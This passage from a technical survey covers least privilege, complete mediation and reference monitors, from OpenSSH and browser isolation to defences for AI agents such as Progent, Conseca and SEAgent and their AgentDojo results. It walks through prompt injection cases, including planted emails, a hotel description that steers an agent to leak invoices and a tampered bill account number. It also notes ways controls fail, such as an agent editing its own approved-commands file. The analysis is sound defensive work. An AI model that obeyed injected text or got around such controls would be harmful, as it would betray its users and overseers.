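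The processes still share a processor. Meltdown, a related flaw disclosed at the same time, let programs read the memory of the operating system's kernel across a boundary that the processor was supposed to enforce. Reis and colleagues assumed that the operating system's boundary between processes would hold, and left defending against attacks across it to the makers of operating systems and processors. In the earlier formula, Site Isolation reduced the reach of a rendering process, but flaws that cross between processes still count towards p_T, the chance that the enforcing mechanism fails. Eliminating the shared processor would mean giving every website its own, which is impractical for a browser with thirty tabs open.

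OpenSSH's developers dealt with the shared hardware differently. According to Solar Designer's message, in 2019 they began encrypting private keys in memory whenever sshd was not using them. The encryption key is derived from 16 kilobytes of random data. Memory can still leak, but an attacker who can read only small pieces has to recover far more of it before the private key is usable.

Spectre is among the best evidence that isolation can protect against flaws nobody has foreseen. Google's engineers had designed Site Isolation to contain bugs in the rendering engine, but it also limited Spectre, an attack that needed no bug. But Spectre also broke an assumption behind the 2008 design, that software checks could keep websites apart within a process. Reis and colleagues described this assumption as fundamental to all earlier browser designs. Careful engineers had relied on it, and a boundary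 that looks sound today may rest on a similar mistake.

### Holes that stay open and footholds that stay useful

In a 2007 retrospective on his mail server qmail, Daniel Bernstein objected that minimizing privilege limits damage but rarely fixes security holes. This is true of every case above. The five flaws that Provos and colleagues considered still needed repair after they divided the program. In the formula, privilege separation reduces v(R_i) but leaves p_i, the chance of capture, roughly unchanged. The 2024 flaw also supports Bernstein's objection, because it was in the trusted code, where only better code or less of it could have helped.

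Bernstein's objection is strongest where developers treat a sandbox as a reason to tolerate bad code inside it. It is weaker as an argument against splitting programs, because developers can fix only the holes they find. OpenSSH's developers could not have found the zlib flaw by reading their own code. Splitting a program also makes repairs somewhat easier. Provos and colleagues estimated that after the split, only a third of OpenSSH's code needed intensive auditing, and they had to tidy up the connections between its parts before they could separate them. Bernstein's own program, qmail, took a similar approach, and Lefeuvre and colleagues list it with OpenSSH among the early examples that later work on dividing programs followed.

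Filipe Almeida (2002) raised another objection in *Re: OpenSSH Vulns*, soon after OpenSSH adopted its division. A contributor to a security mailing list had argued that, with so little code running as root, the number of holes in the rest didn't matter. Almeida replied that an attacker who controls the child process is still a user on the machine, and can use it as a relay into a company's internal network or to attack other computers that trust it. He added that the attacker might also be able to steal the server's private keys.

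The design is meant to prevent key theft by having the child process destroy its copies of the private keys before it deals with the client. This protection depends on the code being correct. In 2024, researchers studying Red Hat's modified version found a faulty check that looked as if it might leave private keys in the child process, but closer inspection showed that it affected only log messages.

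Almeida was right about the network. Provos and colleagues acknowledged that their division could not prevent a captured child from making network connections and abusing the trust that other machines placed in it. They suggested adding a separate tool to restrict which requests the child can make to the operating system. OpenSSH now uses such a filter on Linux, but for years sshd logged an error and carried on if the filter failed to start. Since July 2026, sshd has treated that failure as fatal, unless it was built with the filter turned off.

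Calling the child process "unprivileged" is misleading, because it can still use whatever access the machine's position on the network allows, as well as any kernel flaw that lets it escape. On an isolated machine, this may be of little use to an attacker, but on a company's gateway to its internal network, it could be more useful than anything stored on the gateway.

### How good the evidence is

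Privilege separation has succeeded in OpenSSH and in browsers, but Lefeuvre and colleagues found that it is far from common practice. For example, researchers have long recommended keeping encryption keys in a separate compartment, yet the leading encryption libraries have not adopted a workable way to do it. When developers do divide a program, they still decide by hand where each boundary goes in most cases. Giving a part too few privileges makes it noticeably unreliable, but giving it too many can go undetected because the program still works.

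Automatic tools reduce this work but provide weaker security. A tool can trace which parts of a program use the same data, but it generally cannot distinguish a secret key from a window title. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that more automated methods take less account of what the program means and are less able to prevent confused deputies and leaks.

They also found that researchers define the parts, the attacker and the trusted code so differently that their results often cannot be compared. Even the two best-known evaluations used different measures. Provos and colleagues counted lines of code and examined five flaws in the program they had divided, while Barth and colleagues classified a year of flaws in other people's browsers. Both reported a figure near 70%, but the first is a share of code and the second is a share of serious flaws. In both studies, the people who designed the boundary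 also judged which flaws it would contain. It would be a harder test to have an outsider try to escape from a captured component, and the later fixes to Site Isolation suggest that such tests find problems the designers missed.

### Sandboxes for agents

An AI agent divides naturally into the model and the software that carries out its tool calls. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies OpenSSH's design to this division. The model runs in a process that can only propose actions. A separate process, which the model cannot modify, checks each proposal and carries out those it accepts. If the agent delegates work to other agents, they run under the same restrictions and cannot read the first agent's memory.

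Fokou tested the boundary without a model, sending harmful tool calls straight to the checking process as an attacker in full control of the model would. The results therefore do not depend on how well a particular model resists malicious prompts. In its default configuration, the system blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, letting about three through, and Fokou reported that it blocked no legitimate actions. A stricter configuration blocked all 280 attacks. Fokou built the system and ran the evaluation himself, so these figures show that the approach can work, but not how well it would work against attackers who had studied it.

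OpenSSH's monitor never has to decide whether to hand over the private key, because there is no request for it. An agent, by contrast, often has a tool that runs any command the model writes. Listing that tool as permitted in a table does very little to limit what the model can do with it, so the checking process has to judge each command. Fokou's system uses fixed rules for most decisions and a classifier or a second language model for harder ones. An attacker can keep rephrasing a command until one of these makes a mistake.

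Giving an agent narrower tools can restore some of the certainty that OpenSSH offers. A tool that saves a summary to one folder needs a path check, which is much easier to get right than a judgement about whether a command is malicious. A tool that sends a prepared reply to the original sender cannot forward invoices to a stranger, whatever the model outputs. Narrower tools also make the agent less flexible, and people often choose agents for their flexibility.

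Model-written code is harder to narrow down in this way, because its purpose is to do things that no existing tool does. It can still run like OpenSSH's child, in a process that starts with no files and no privileges. Suppose a user wants a chart of last month's sales. The surrounding software can copy the sales file into a sandbox without network access, run the code there and take out only the finished image. Malicious code could then draw a false chart or waste computing time, but it could not read the user's email or send the sales figures to anyone. It would have to escape the sandbox to do more, which usually requires finding a flaw in the kernel or the processor. Running the code in the agent's own process would remove this protection and, judging by OpenSSH's measurements, save very little time.

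Code that needs the network, for example to install a library, is harder to isolate. Giving it general access recreates the problem that Almeida described, because the sandbox becomes a relay into its network. Restricting it to a list of approved addresses reduces the risk, but the code can still send data out through an approved site that accepts uploads.

IsolateGPT, a research design, isolates an agent's applications from each other, much as Site Isolation does with websites. If a travel application and a mail application run in separate processes, a malicious travel application cannot open the mailbox directly. It could still use the mail application as a confused deputy, so the software between them has to check each request without trusting information from either application, as Chrome's main process does.

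Running tools in separate processes is not enough if one model reads all their output. Suppose a single model receives the output of an agent's mail tool and travel tool, each of which runs in a perfectly isolated sandbox. A malicious instruction in a hotel description can lead the model to request last week's invoices from the mail tool and pass them to the travel tool as a "special request" to the hotel. Both tools have stayed inside their sandboxes and carried out the requests they received. The model is the common mechanism here, much as the shared rendering process was for websites.

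Lefeuvre and colleagues distinguish two ways to divide a program. A designer can separate code, for example by putting each library in its own compartment, or separate data, by running a fresh copy of the same code for each client. Sandboxing each tool separates code. To keep invoices away from hotel descriptions, the designer has to separate data as well, by giving each task its own copy of the model with its own memory and only the tools it needs. The copy that reads hotel descriptions would then have no mail tool to call and no invoices in its memory to leak. This takes more computing, and it does not help when a single task needs both the mailbox and the web. For such tasks, some designs also split the model's work, so that one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

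## Deciding which privileges a task needs

To give each task its own sandbox and only the tools it needs, somebody has to know which tools those are. OpenSSH's developers could work this out once, by studying their own program and writing a short table of permitted requests. Most organizations have many programs and users, whose needs keep changing. For them, least privilege is mainly a problem of writing policy, the rules for which operations each program or user may perform on which objects.

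### Granting too much and granting too little

Let G be the set of privileges that a program holds and N the set that its job needs. The program is over-privileged if it holds something it does not need, and under-privileged if it needs something it does not hold. Each error has a simple ratio:

over-privilege = |G \ N| / |G|

under-privilege = |N \ G| / |N|

G \ N is everything in G that is not in N, and bars around a set give its number of members. Suppose an assistant may read mail, read the calendar, send mail and delete mail, and its task is to summarize the mail and calendar in a file. It doesn't need two of its four privileges, sending and deleting mail, so its over-privilege is 50%. It lacks one of the three it needs, writing to a file, so its under-privilege is 33%.

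Both ratios are zero only when G and N are identical. That is hard to arrange when one policy has to cover many requests. Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests about a mailbox. All of them require reading mail, 50 also require reading the calendar, 20 require sending mail and 5 require deleting it, which makes 175 needs in total. An administrator who writes a single policy for all 100 requests has these choices:

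| The policy allows | Over-privilege | Under-privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | 0% | 43% |
| Reading mail and the calendar | 25% | 14% |
| The same, and sending mail | 43% | 3% |
| The same, and deleting mail | 56% | 0% |

Each privilege an administrator adds is useful for some requests and an unnecessary risk during the others. A separate policy for each request could eliminate both missing and unneeded privileges, but only if the policy writer knew what each request would need.

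The ratios count all privileges equally, although a component that can send mail can do far more damage than one that can only read a calendar. A designer who can quantify the damage should use the component's reach instead, as in the earlier bound.

Excess privileges don't cause the visible failures that missing ones do, as in the divided programs that Lefeuvre and colleagues reviewed. Administrators therefore hear only about missing privileges, which they correct by granting more.

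### When people write the rules

Over-privilege is comparatively easy to measure in a phone app. An analyst can list the protected functions the app calls, look up the permission each one requires, and compare those with the permissions the developer requested. Even so, phone permissions have not limited apps to the access they need. Citing research on Android, including a 2011 study by Felt and colleagues, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) write in *Contextual Agent Security* that developers can abuse permissions and that users may grant too many to use an app.

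Tsai and Bagdasarian, who work at Google, also tested two simple, fixed policies, written by hand, on an AI agent that could manage files and email on a Linux computer. They gave the agent 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email. With no policy, it completed an average of 14.0 tasks over five trials. A permissive policy, which allowed everything except deletion, reduced this to 12.2. A restrictive policy, which blocked every action that changes anything, reduced it to zero, because every task involved writing something. Under the permissive policy, the agent still followed instructions in a planted message to forward confidential email.

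A careful administrator could tailor access to each person's work, but this takes time. The computer scientist Butler Lampson has argued that fine-grained access control costs more to manage than most organizations will pay. A company with 500 employees and 2,000 shared folders has a million combinations of person and folder, even before separating permission to read from permission to write. The usual shortcut is to put people into groups and grant access to the whole group. Many members then have access to folders they never open, but some of this excess is deliberate because managing groups takes much less work.

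Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what the finer rules would protect. In the earlier online shop example, halving the photo program's reach lowered the yearly bound on expected loss by 0.25, while halving the order program's reach lowered it by 1.5. If each finer rule costs 1.0 a year to write and maintain, the owner should halve the reach of the order program only. Lampson's argument is thus a good reason not to apply least privilege to the same degree everywhere. The argument also depends on the cost of writing policies, which could fall sharply if software did the work.

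### One GitLab issue and two requests

Agents need such software more than phones do, because nobody can analyze an agent's code to find out which privileges it will need. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the needed set for a request as the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's intent, including the details of each action, such as the recipient of a message. Any action outside that set counts as privilege escalation. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the set is often unknown in advance, and they define it by reference to an oracle, an imaginary judge who always knows the answer.

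Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with GitLab, a website where programmers store code and discuss problems under numbered issues. A user tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent needs to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and it should have no access to anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. No developer could have written this policy in advance, because it depends on the issue number the user types.

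The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs to read the discussion but not to comment on it. If it keeps the first policy, it can still comment while it reads what other people have written, and one of them may have planted an instruction to post something in the user's name. It should therefore lose the right to comment before it starts to read.

One way to do this is to clear the agent's memory and derive a new policy from the new request. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure but point out that the agent loses everything it has learned. If the user had said only "now summarize it", an agent with no memory of the earlier conversation would not know what "it" meant. The alternative is to keep the memory and derive the new policy from all of it. But the memory already contains text from the issue page, so an attacker who can write on that page can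 try to influence the policy as well as the agent's actions.

In a further variation, the agent finds that issue 745 depends on another issue and decides to summarize both. The user would probably welcome this, but text on a web page has led the agent to seek access that the request did not mention, as also happens in a prompt injection. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by where the text came from and how much it changes the task. They suggest writing policies in a language precise enough for software to work out how each change affects the agent's overall privileges.

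### Writing the policy from the request

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the documentation of the available tools and any other information the developer trusts. In the prototype, the trusted information included usernames, email addresses and file names, but not the contents of files or emails. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it, which arguments are acceptable and why. Ordinary software then checks every command against the policy. An injected instruction can still mislead the agent, but it can't change the policy because the policy has already been written.

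For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model prohibited deletion and allowed sending only if Alice was the sender, the recipient was at the company's domain and the subject line contained "urgent". These rules are much narrower than general permission to send mail, but the recipient pattern is still too broad. As printed, it accepts any address that contains the company's domain, including an outside address whose domain merely begins with the same characters. According to the rule's explanation, however, the recipient must be one of the company's users. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on expert reviewers to notice when a rule and its explanation disagree, and this example suggests that the reviewers would have to read the patterns closely.

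With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks, slightly fewer than with the permissive policy. It failed some tasks because the policy blocked a step that wasn't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and the agent did not find another way. To test security, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

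That exception shows the limit of any policy written only from the request. When a user tells an agent to follow any instructions in an email, the request does not contain enough information to distinguish the manager's instructions from an attacker's. The policy writer must either permit a broad range of actions or prevent the agent from doing the job.

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) starts in the same way but can change the policy as the agent works. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The agent finds that the list calls for posting a summary of recent mail to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. A language model therefore proposes a second policy that also allows reading recent mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. Once the agent has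 looked up the name, the model proposes a third policy that allows posting only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The current policy doesn't allow sending email, so the software blocks the agent's attempt, and the agent goes on to post its summary.

Before any new policy takes effect, Progent compares it with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if

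A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Every other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. The comparison covers all possible arguments as well as tool names. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, to find out whether any call exists that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. No language model takes part in this check, so a misled model cannot quietly give the agent more privileges.

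In the GitLab example, moving from the comment to the summary is a narrowing, because the agent could already open issue 745 and only loses the right to write there. Following the link to the second issue is an expansion. Progent can detect the expansion, but it can't determine whether the user would want it. The approver has to decide that, and may be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or rejects every expansion. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6% of the updates were expansions. Reviewing that many carefully is a small burden, but users can do it only if they understand the requests.

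*Progent* also allows fixed rules that apply to every task, such as a company's ban on sending certain data outside, and no policy generated for a single request can override them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such rules, and that hostile tool results may lead an update to loosen the restrictions. The solver detects when an update expands the agent's privileges, but the agent still gets them if the approver accepts everything. It therefore answers the second objection only where the approver refuses bad expansions.

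### Settling the rules before the request

Another remedy is mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that users and programs cannot change, so the system does not need to generate a policy for each request. Ji and colleagues apply this to agents in a system called SEAgent. Someone labels every agent, tool and database with its security-relevant properties, and general rules determine which sequences of actions between them are acceptable. SEAgent can allow a sequence, block it or ask the user.

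In one example, guests at a smart home can leave messages for the owner, and the owner's agent can open the front door. A guest might leave a message telling the agent to unlock it. A rule that stops guest messages from influencing the lock would prevent this whatever the owner had asked for, and nobody would have to predict the guest's wording. But the same rule would stop the agent from letting in guests who left the right code, even if the owner wanted it to. Fixed rules are best suited to actions that are almost never appropriate in a given situation.

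Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its privileges only in response to hostile input. The second assumption is too narrow for scenario-independent assurance, because it leaves out a model that makes a mistake or has aims of its own. A rule about the front door could also stop such a model, but a system designed on that assumption may have no rules for dangerous sequences that begin without hostile input.

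Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding tools from the model until it needs them. Their method, RACG, requires each tool to have a description of what it needs before it can run, what it produces and how dangerous it is. Software uses these descriptions to plan the steps from the current situation to the user's goal. It shows the model only the tools for the next step, so an agent summarizing an email is not shown the tool for sending one.

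The planner gives each route a score and picks the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool, such as a search, adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1, and a high-risk tool, such as one that sends money, adds 4. The setting λ determines how many extra steps the planner will take to avoid risk. A medium- or high-risk tool also stays hidden until a trusted step has established a particular fact, such as that the user has confirmed a payment.

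A wrong value of λ can cause under-privilege, where a task has too few privileges to finish. With λ at 0.5, the planner sometimes chose a short route through a dangerous tool that had no authorization. The software then hid the tool, so the task could not continue. Half of the tasks that required a risky action failed this way. With λ at 2, the planner took the longer route through the authorization step, and none of them failed.

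The quality of the descriptions matters as much as the setting. Two people labelled the 100 tools in Iyer and Babu's test and chose the higher rating when they disagreed. They disagreed, for example, about whether rescheduling a calendar event is high-risk when the event might be a legal deadline. Some of the authorizations are weak. For instance, the step that reads an email also provides the approval needed to delete it. The planner would still hide the delete tool from an agent whose goal did not involve deletion, but an agent with a legitimate reason to delete one message would face little further checking.

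All these methods restrict tools, but an agent can also have too much information. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent agent that keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each task. A filter gives the temporary agent only the personal data that the task requires. An agent booking a trip to Paris would receive the dates and the user's seating preference but not the user's medical records, so a malicious flight listing could not make it reveal them. Like the other methods, this requires a judgement about what the task needs. In the proposed design, software adjusts the filter based on how tasks turn out, and a separate set of fixed checks remains in place in case the adjustments go wrong.

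Each method turns the work that Lampson worried about into a different task. Conseca's developers have to decide which information to trust, and Progent's users have to judge expansions of privileges. SEAgent and RACG require people to label tools, but the same labels work for many requests. Labeling suits a company with a stable set of tools better than a user who installs new ones every week.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

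Researchers have tested many defences on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated applications that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, created to measure how well agents work when some of the data they read is hostile. A test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The user might ask how many appointments he has today, while an email in his inbox tells the agent to send a security code to the attacker. The first version had four environments:

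| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The attacker's text appears where outsiders could plausibly put it, such as in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated applications to see whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that deceived the agent might also deceive the judge.

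AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of combinations of a user task and an attack in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of those combinations in which the attacker achieves their goal. A defence needs good results on all three, since an agent that refuses every tool call is safe but completes almost no tasks.

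In 2024, the best agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks when not under attack, and attacks succeeded against them less than 25% of the time. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. Some later models resist attacks much better. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 39.9% of the time with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 6.8% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4, released a year later.

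### How the defences performed

The four evaluations used different models, tasks and attacks, so their figures do not support a ranking.

| Defence and test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little or none |
| Progent with its first policy only, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 2.5% | Little or none |
| Progent, ASB (another injection benchmark) | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little or none |
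| Conseca, 20 tasks of its own | Agent forwarded mail inappropriately | Forwarding blocked in all tasks but one | Fell from 70% to 60% |
| SEAgent, AgentDojo and other attack tests | Not comparable across tests | 0% | Little or none, on separate benchmarks |
| RACG, 240 attacks of its own | 100% | 0% | None |

Most of Progent's improvement on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything hostile. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the many requests that state clearly what the user wants. The tests also used one hand-written rule that always allowed harmless-looking read-only tools, so the model mainly had to decide which actions to allow.

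Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler defence in which a language model picks a list of tools for the task and removes the others. The simpler defence blocked fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work. A tool list can include or exclude a payment tool, but cannot restrict it to one recipient. If the user's task involves any payment, the attacker gets full use of the tool.

The 1.0% attack success rate is limited evidence about Progent's formal guarantee, because Shi and colleagues represented a careless user by having the system approve every expansion automatically. The solver's warnings had no effect, so the result depended on how often the policy-writing model proposed a harmful permission. Three kinds of attack aimed at that model raised the rate only slightly, which is encouraging but doesn't establish an upper limit. Refusing all expansions lowered the rate to slightly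 below 1.0%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer never allowed unrestricted payments and always rejected malicious addresses.

RACG's 0% attack success rate is better supported, but the claim is narrower. Iyer and Babu used a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible. With all 100 tools visible, every attack succeeded. Showing only the tools useful for the next step, without considering risk, reduced the success rate to 25%, and adding the authorization rule reduced it to zero. Seven real language models gave the same 25% and 0%, which isn't surprising, because a model cannot call a tool that the software doesn't offer. When Iyer and Babu let the attacker forge the authorization, the success rate returned to 25%. They also wrote the tasks, risk ratings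 and attacks themselves, and 25% is the share of tasks that they built with a dangerous shortcut.

The attack success rate against SEAgent was 0% for every attack type that Ji and colleagues tested. They measured its effect on ordinary work on benchmarks other than AgentDojo, where it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's applications, completed up to 34% fewer. Like Fokou, Ji and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, so their results do not show what an attacker who had studied the rules could do.

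### Attacks that need no extra privilege

Even a perfect least-privilege policy lets the agent do whatever its task requires, and an attacker may need nothing more. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, so the agent has to read the file and send money to the account listed there. If an attacker has changed the account number, paying the attacker appears to be what the task requires. A policy could limit the amount or require a known recipient, but the user's request alone isn't enough to determine whether the account number is correct.

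Shi and colleagues exclude attacks of this kind. They also removed two of AgentDojo's attacker goals, in which the attacker tries to make the agent choose a different, legitimate hotel. They reasoned that an attacker who controls the hotel listings can change them, and that even a person could not detect this. That is a fair account of what privilege control can do, but the two goals made up 40 of the 629 combinations in the first version of the benchmark, so Progent's results do not cover the whole benchmark.

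Controls on tool calls also don't prevent false answers. An injected instruction might lead an agent to leave a serious complaint out of a summary, and the user might act on that summary, without any tool call breaking the policy. Progent also doesn't cover agents that work by clicking on a screen, because its rules apply to named tools with readable arguments.

The first version of AgentDojo also lacked some of the most damaging attacker goals. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the US AI Safety Institute extended it in a joint exercise with its British counterpart. The extended version, *agentdojo inspect*, adds attacks that steal large amounts of data and a command-line environment in which the attacker tries to run code. A list of permitted tools restricts very little in that environment.

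AgentDojo's user tasks may also make policy writing look easier than it is. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. The agent finds instructions during these tasks and should follow the helpful ones. A first policy written from the request would give the agent too few privileges for such tasks, and every helpful instruction that needed a new tool would require expanding the policy. The share of updates that need approval, 6% on AgentDojo, could then be much higher, and the approver would have to tell helpful instructions from hostile ones far more often.

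## Checking every access

A policy has an effect only if something enforces it. A rule that forbids a program to open the payroll file doesn't protect the file if the program can reach it by an unchecked route. Complete mediation is meant to rule out such routes.

### What a check involves

Suppose a program run by an employee called Alice asks to read the payroll file. The system first establishes who is asking, usually from a login it verified earlier. It then identifies the requested object (the payroll file) and operation (reading), and looks up what Alice is allowed to do. Saltzer and Schroeder described two ways to record these permissions. An access control list belongs to the file and names everyone who may use it, while a capability is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object. Finally, the system carries out the request or refuses it. A cautiously designed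 system also refuses when no rule applies.

Each step can fail separately. If the request comes through a confused deputy, the system checks the deputy's authority instead of Alice's. If a name refers to one file during the check and another during the read, the system has approved the wrong object. If the system relies on a lookup of Alice's authority from yesterday, she may have lost that authority since.

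*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set three conditions for the reference monitor, the component that checks access. It must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

If some accesses go unchecked, an attacker can bypass the monitor by using those. If attackers can tamper with the monitor, they can change its decisions, as when an agent can edit the settings file that lists its own approved commands. A monitor that is too large to analyze might still work perfectly, but nobody could show that it does, so any claim about the limits of harm would be unsupported.

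### Looking for missing checks in Linux

It is hard to tell whether a large system checks every access. In 2001 developers were adding a framework called Linux Security Modules to the Linux kernel to let administrators plug in their own access rules. The framework depends on hooks, which are calls to those rules placed just before sensitive operations. For example, when a program tries to move to a new position in an open file, the kernel fetches its record of the file, calls the hook, and moves the position only if the hook allows it.

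The developers placed the hooks by hand throughout the kernel's source code, rather than intercepting requests at the single boundary where programs call the kernel. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) noted in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* that checks inside the kernel are faster and more secure than checks at that boundary, but that it is harder to verify that they cover everything.

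The same three IBM researchers, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, then tried to find the gaps by analyzing the source code. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002), they used a tool that tracks labels on a program's variables. They labelled each file, network socket or other protected object "unchecked" where it first appeared, and changed the label to "checked" only after a hook. The tool issued a warning for every route by which an unchecked object could reach an operation that required a checked one.

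The tool issued 524 warnings for four parts of the kernel, 431 of them in the networking code. Most were false alarms. Many came from functions that only prepare an object for use or count the programs using it, neither of which needs permission. After Zhang and colleagues discounted the functions they had confirmed as safe, 126 warnings remained. To their surprise, they found only a couple of exploitable errors, and they demonstrated an attack on one.

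This is fairly good news about code written by skilled developers who were trying to check everything. The tool couldn't find every missing check, though. It ignored global variables, which made up less than 2% of the protected objects, and it missed some cases where a program put a new, unchecked object into a variable already labelled "checked". The results also describe a kernel from 2001, and Linux has changed greatly since. The method's main advantage was that developers could repeat it. The builds and analysis took about 40 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time, and the team repeated them on a later version with little extra work.

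### Permission that outlives its withdrawal

A system can check an access correctly but then rely on the result after the permissions have changed. Linux and other Unix systems normally check a file's permissions when a program opens it. The kernel then gives the program a number, called a file descriptor, to use for later reads. If Alice's program opens the payroll file at 9:00 and the owner withdraws her permission at 10:00, the program can keep reading the file until it closes the descriptor, including any salaries added that afternoon.

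Saltzer and Schroeder recognized this problem but offered no simple solution. An owner who discovers that a file contains sensitive data may not want to wait for its current readers to finish, but cutting them off at once may severely disrupt their work. Smith considered ignoring changes in permissions efficient but very risky, especially in distributed systems with programs that run for a long time.

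Checking again at each read helps only if the check covers every way of reading. Linux Security Modules included a hook for each read request, so administrators could withdraw access to files that were already open. But a program can also ask the kernel to map a file into its memory and then read it there without making read requests, so the hook doesn't run. Zhang and colleagues reported this inconsistency. The developers replied that checking each read was optional and meant only for files that were not mapped, and they documented the limitation.

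Systems that store the results of permission checks can also make them expire. Suppose a program accesses a file 1,000 times an hour. If each result lasts an hour, the system needs one lookup instead of 1,000, but a withdrawn permission keeps working for up to an hour, or half an hour on average. If results expire after a minute, the system needs 60 lookups, and the average delay falls to 30 seconds. Whatever the interval, a component's reach has to include everything it can still access through a stored result, or the earlier bound on losses will be too low.

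The result of an access check can even become outdated within a single request. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated an attack that used a request to lock a file, which stops other programs from locking it. The kernel found the file that a descriptor referred to and checked the program's right to lock it. It then passed only the descriptor's number to the locking function, which looked up the file again. Between the two lookups, another part of the attacker's program could make that number refer to a different file, which the kernel would then lock without having checked the program's right to do so.

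The gap was brief, but the attacker could lengthen it by making the kernel wait for data. An attacker might have been able to interfere with the programs that handle logins, because those programs lock a file that any user can open. The Linux developers fixed the error after Zhang and colleagues reported it. Ordinary tests would probably have missed it, because legitimate programs don't need to swap files in the middle of a request.

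### How common the failures are on the web

Thousands of organizations write their own access checks for web applications. A common mistake is to check that a customer has logged in but not that the invoice he requests belongs to him. He can then read another customer's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address.

Such mistakes belong to the category of broken access control, which ranks first in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit group that promotes software security. Twelve named organizations, mostly security companies, and several anonymous ones contributed test results for more than 2.8 million applications, starting in 2021. For each type of weakness, they reported how many applications they had tested and how many had at least one instance, so repeated instances in one application counted only once.

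According to OWASP, "on average, 3.73% of applications tested" had one or more of the 40 weaknesses in its access control category. However, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), a blog post about the list, says 100% had some failure of access control. Both figures could be right if 3.73% is the average for a single weakness, which would fit how OWASP collected its data. If each of the 40 weaknesses affected 3.73% of applications independently, about 78% of applications would have at least one. Depending on how much the weaknesses overlap, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%. The 3.73% figure is therefore not good evidence that 96% of applications check access properly.

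The data have other limits. The applications are not a random sample, and the results mostly cover what automated tools can find. These tools can detect a missing encryption setting, but they usually cannot determine which customer should see which invoice. Besides missing checks, the category now includes attacks that trick a server into making requests for an outsider, which are confused-deputy failures. OWASP's ranking also reflects how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage it can do, so first place does not mean that broken access control is the most frequent problem. Cryptographic failures rank fourth, although their figure is slightly higher, at 3.80%.

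### Checks across a network

In 2012 Smith called complete mediation "a sensible but obsolete view of security decision making", because no single device in a modern network has enough information to make every decision. Many organizations have since moved towards zero trust architecture, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described in Special Publication 800-207 in 2020. In 2021 the US government told its agencies to plan its adoption.

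In an older company network, a firewall examines traffic from outside, but the machines inside accept most connections from one another. An attacker who takes over one laptop can then try to connect to every server. Under zero trust, a machine gets no access just for being inside the network. Each server or application sits behind an enforcement point, which allows a connection only if a decision service approves it. The service can base its decision on information such as the user's identity, the state of the laptop and the current policy.

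This answers part of Smith's objection, because many devices can enforce decisions if they can all consult a service that has the necessary information. But Smith's example was an email with a hidden virus, and knowing who sent the email and from which laptop does not show whether the attachment is malicious. Zero trust revived complete mediation for deciding who may use what, though judging content is still as difficult as Smith said.

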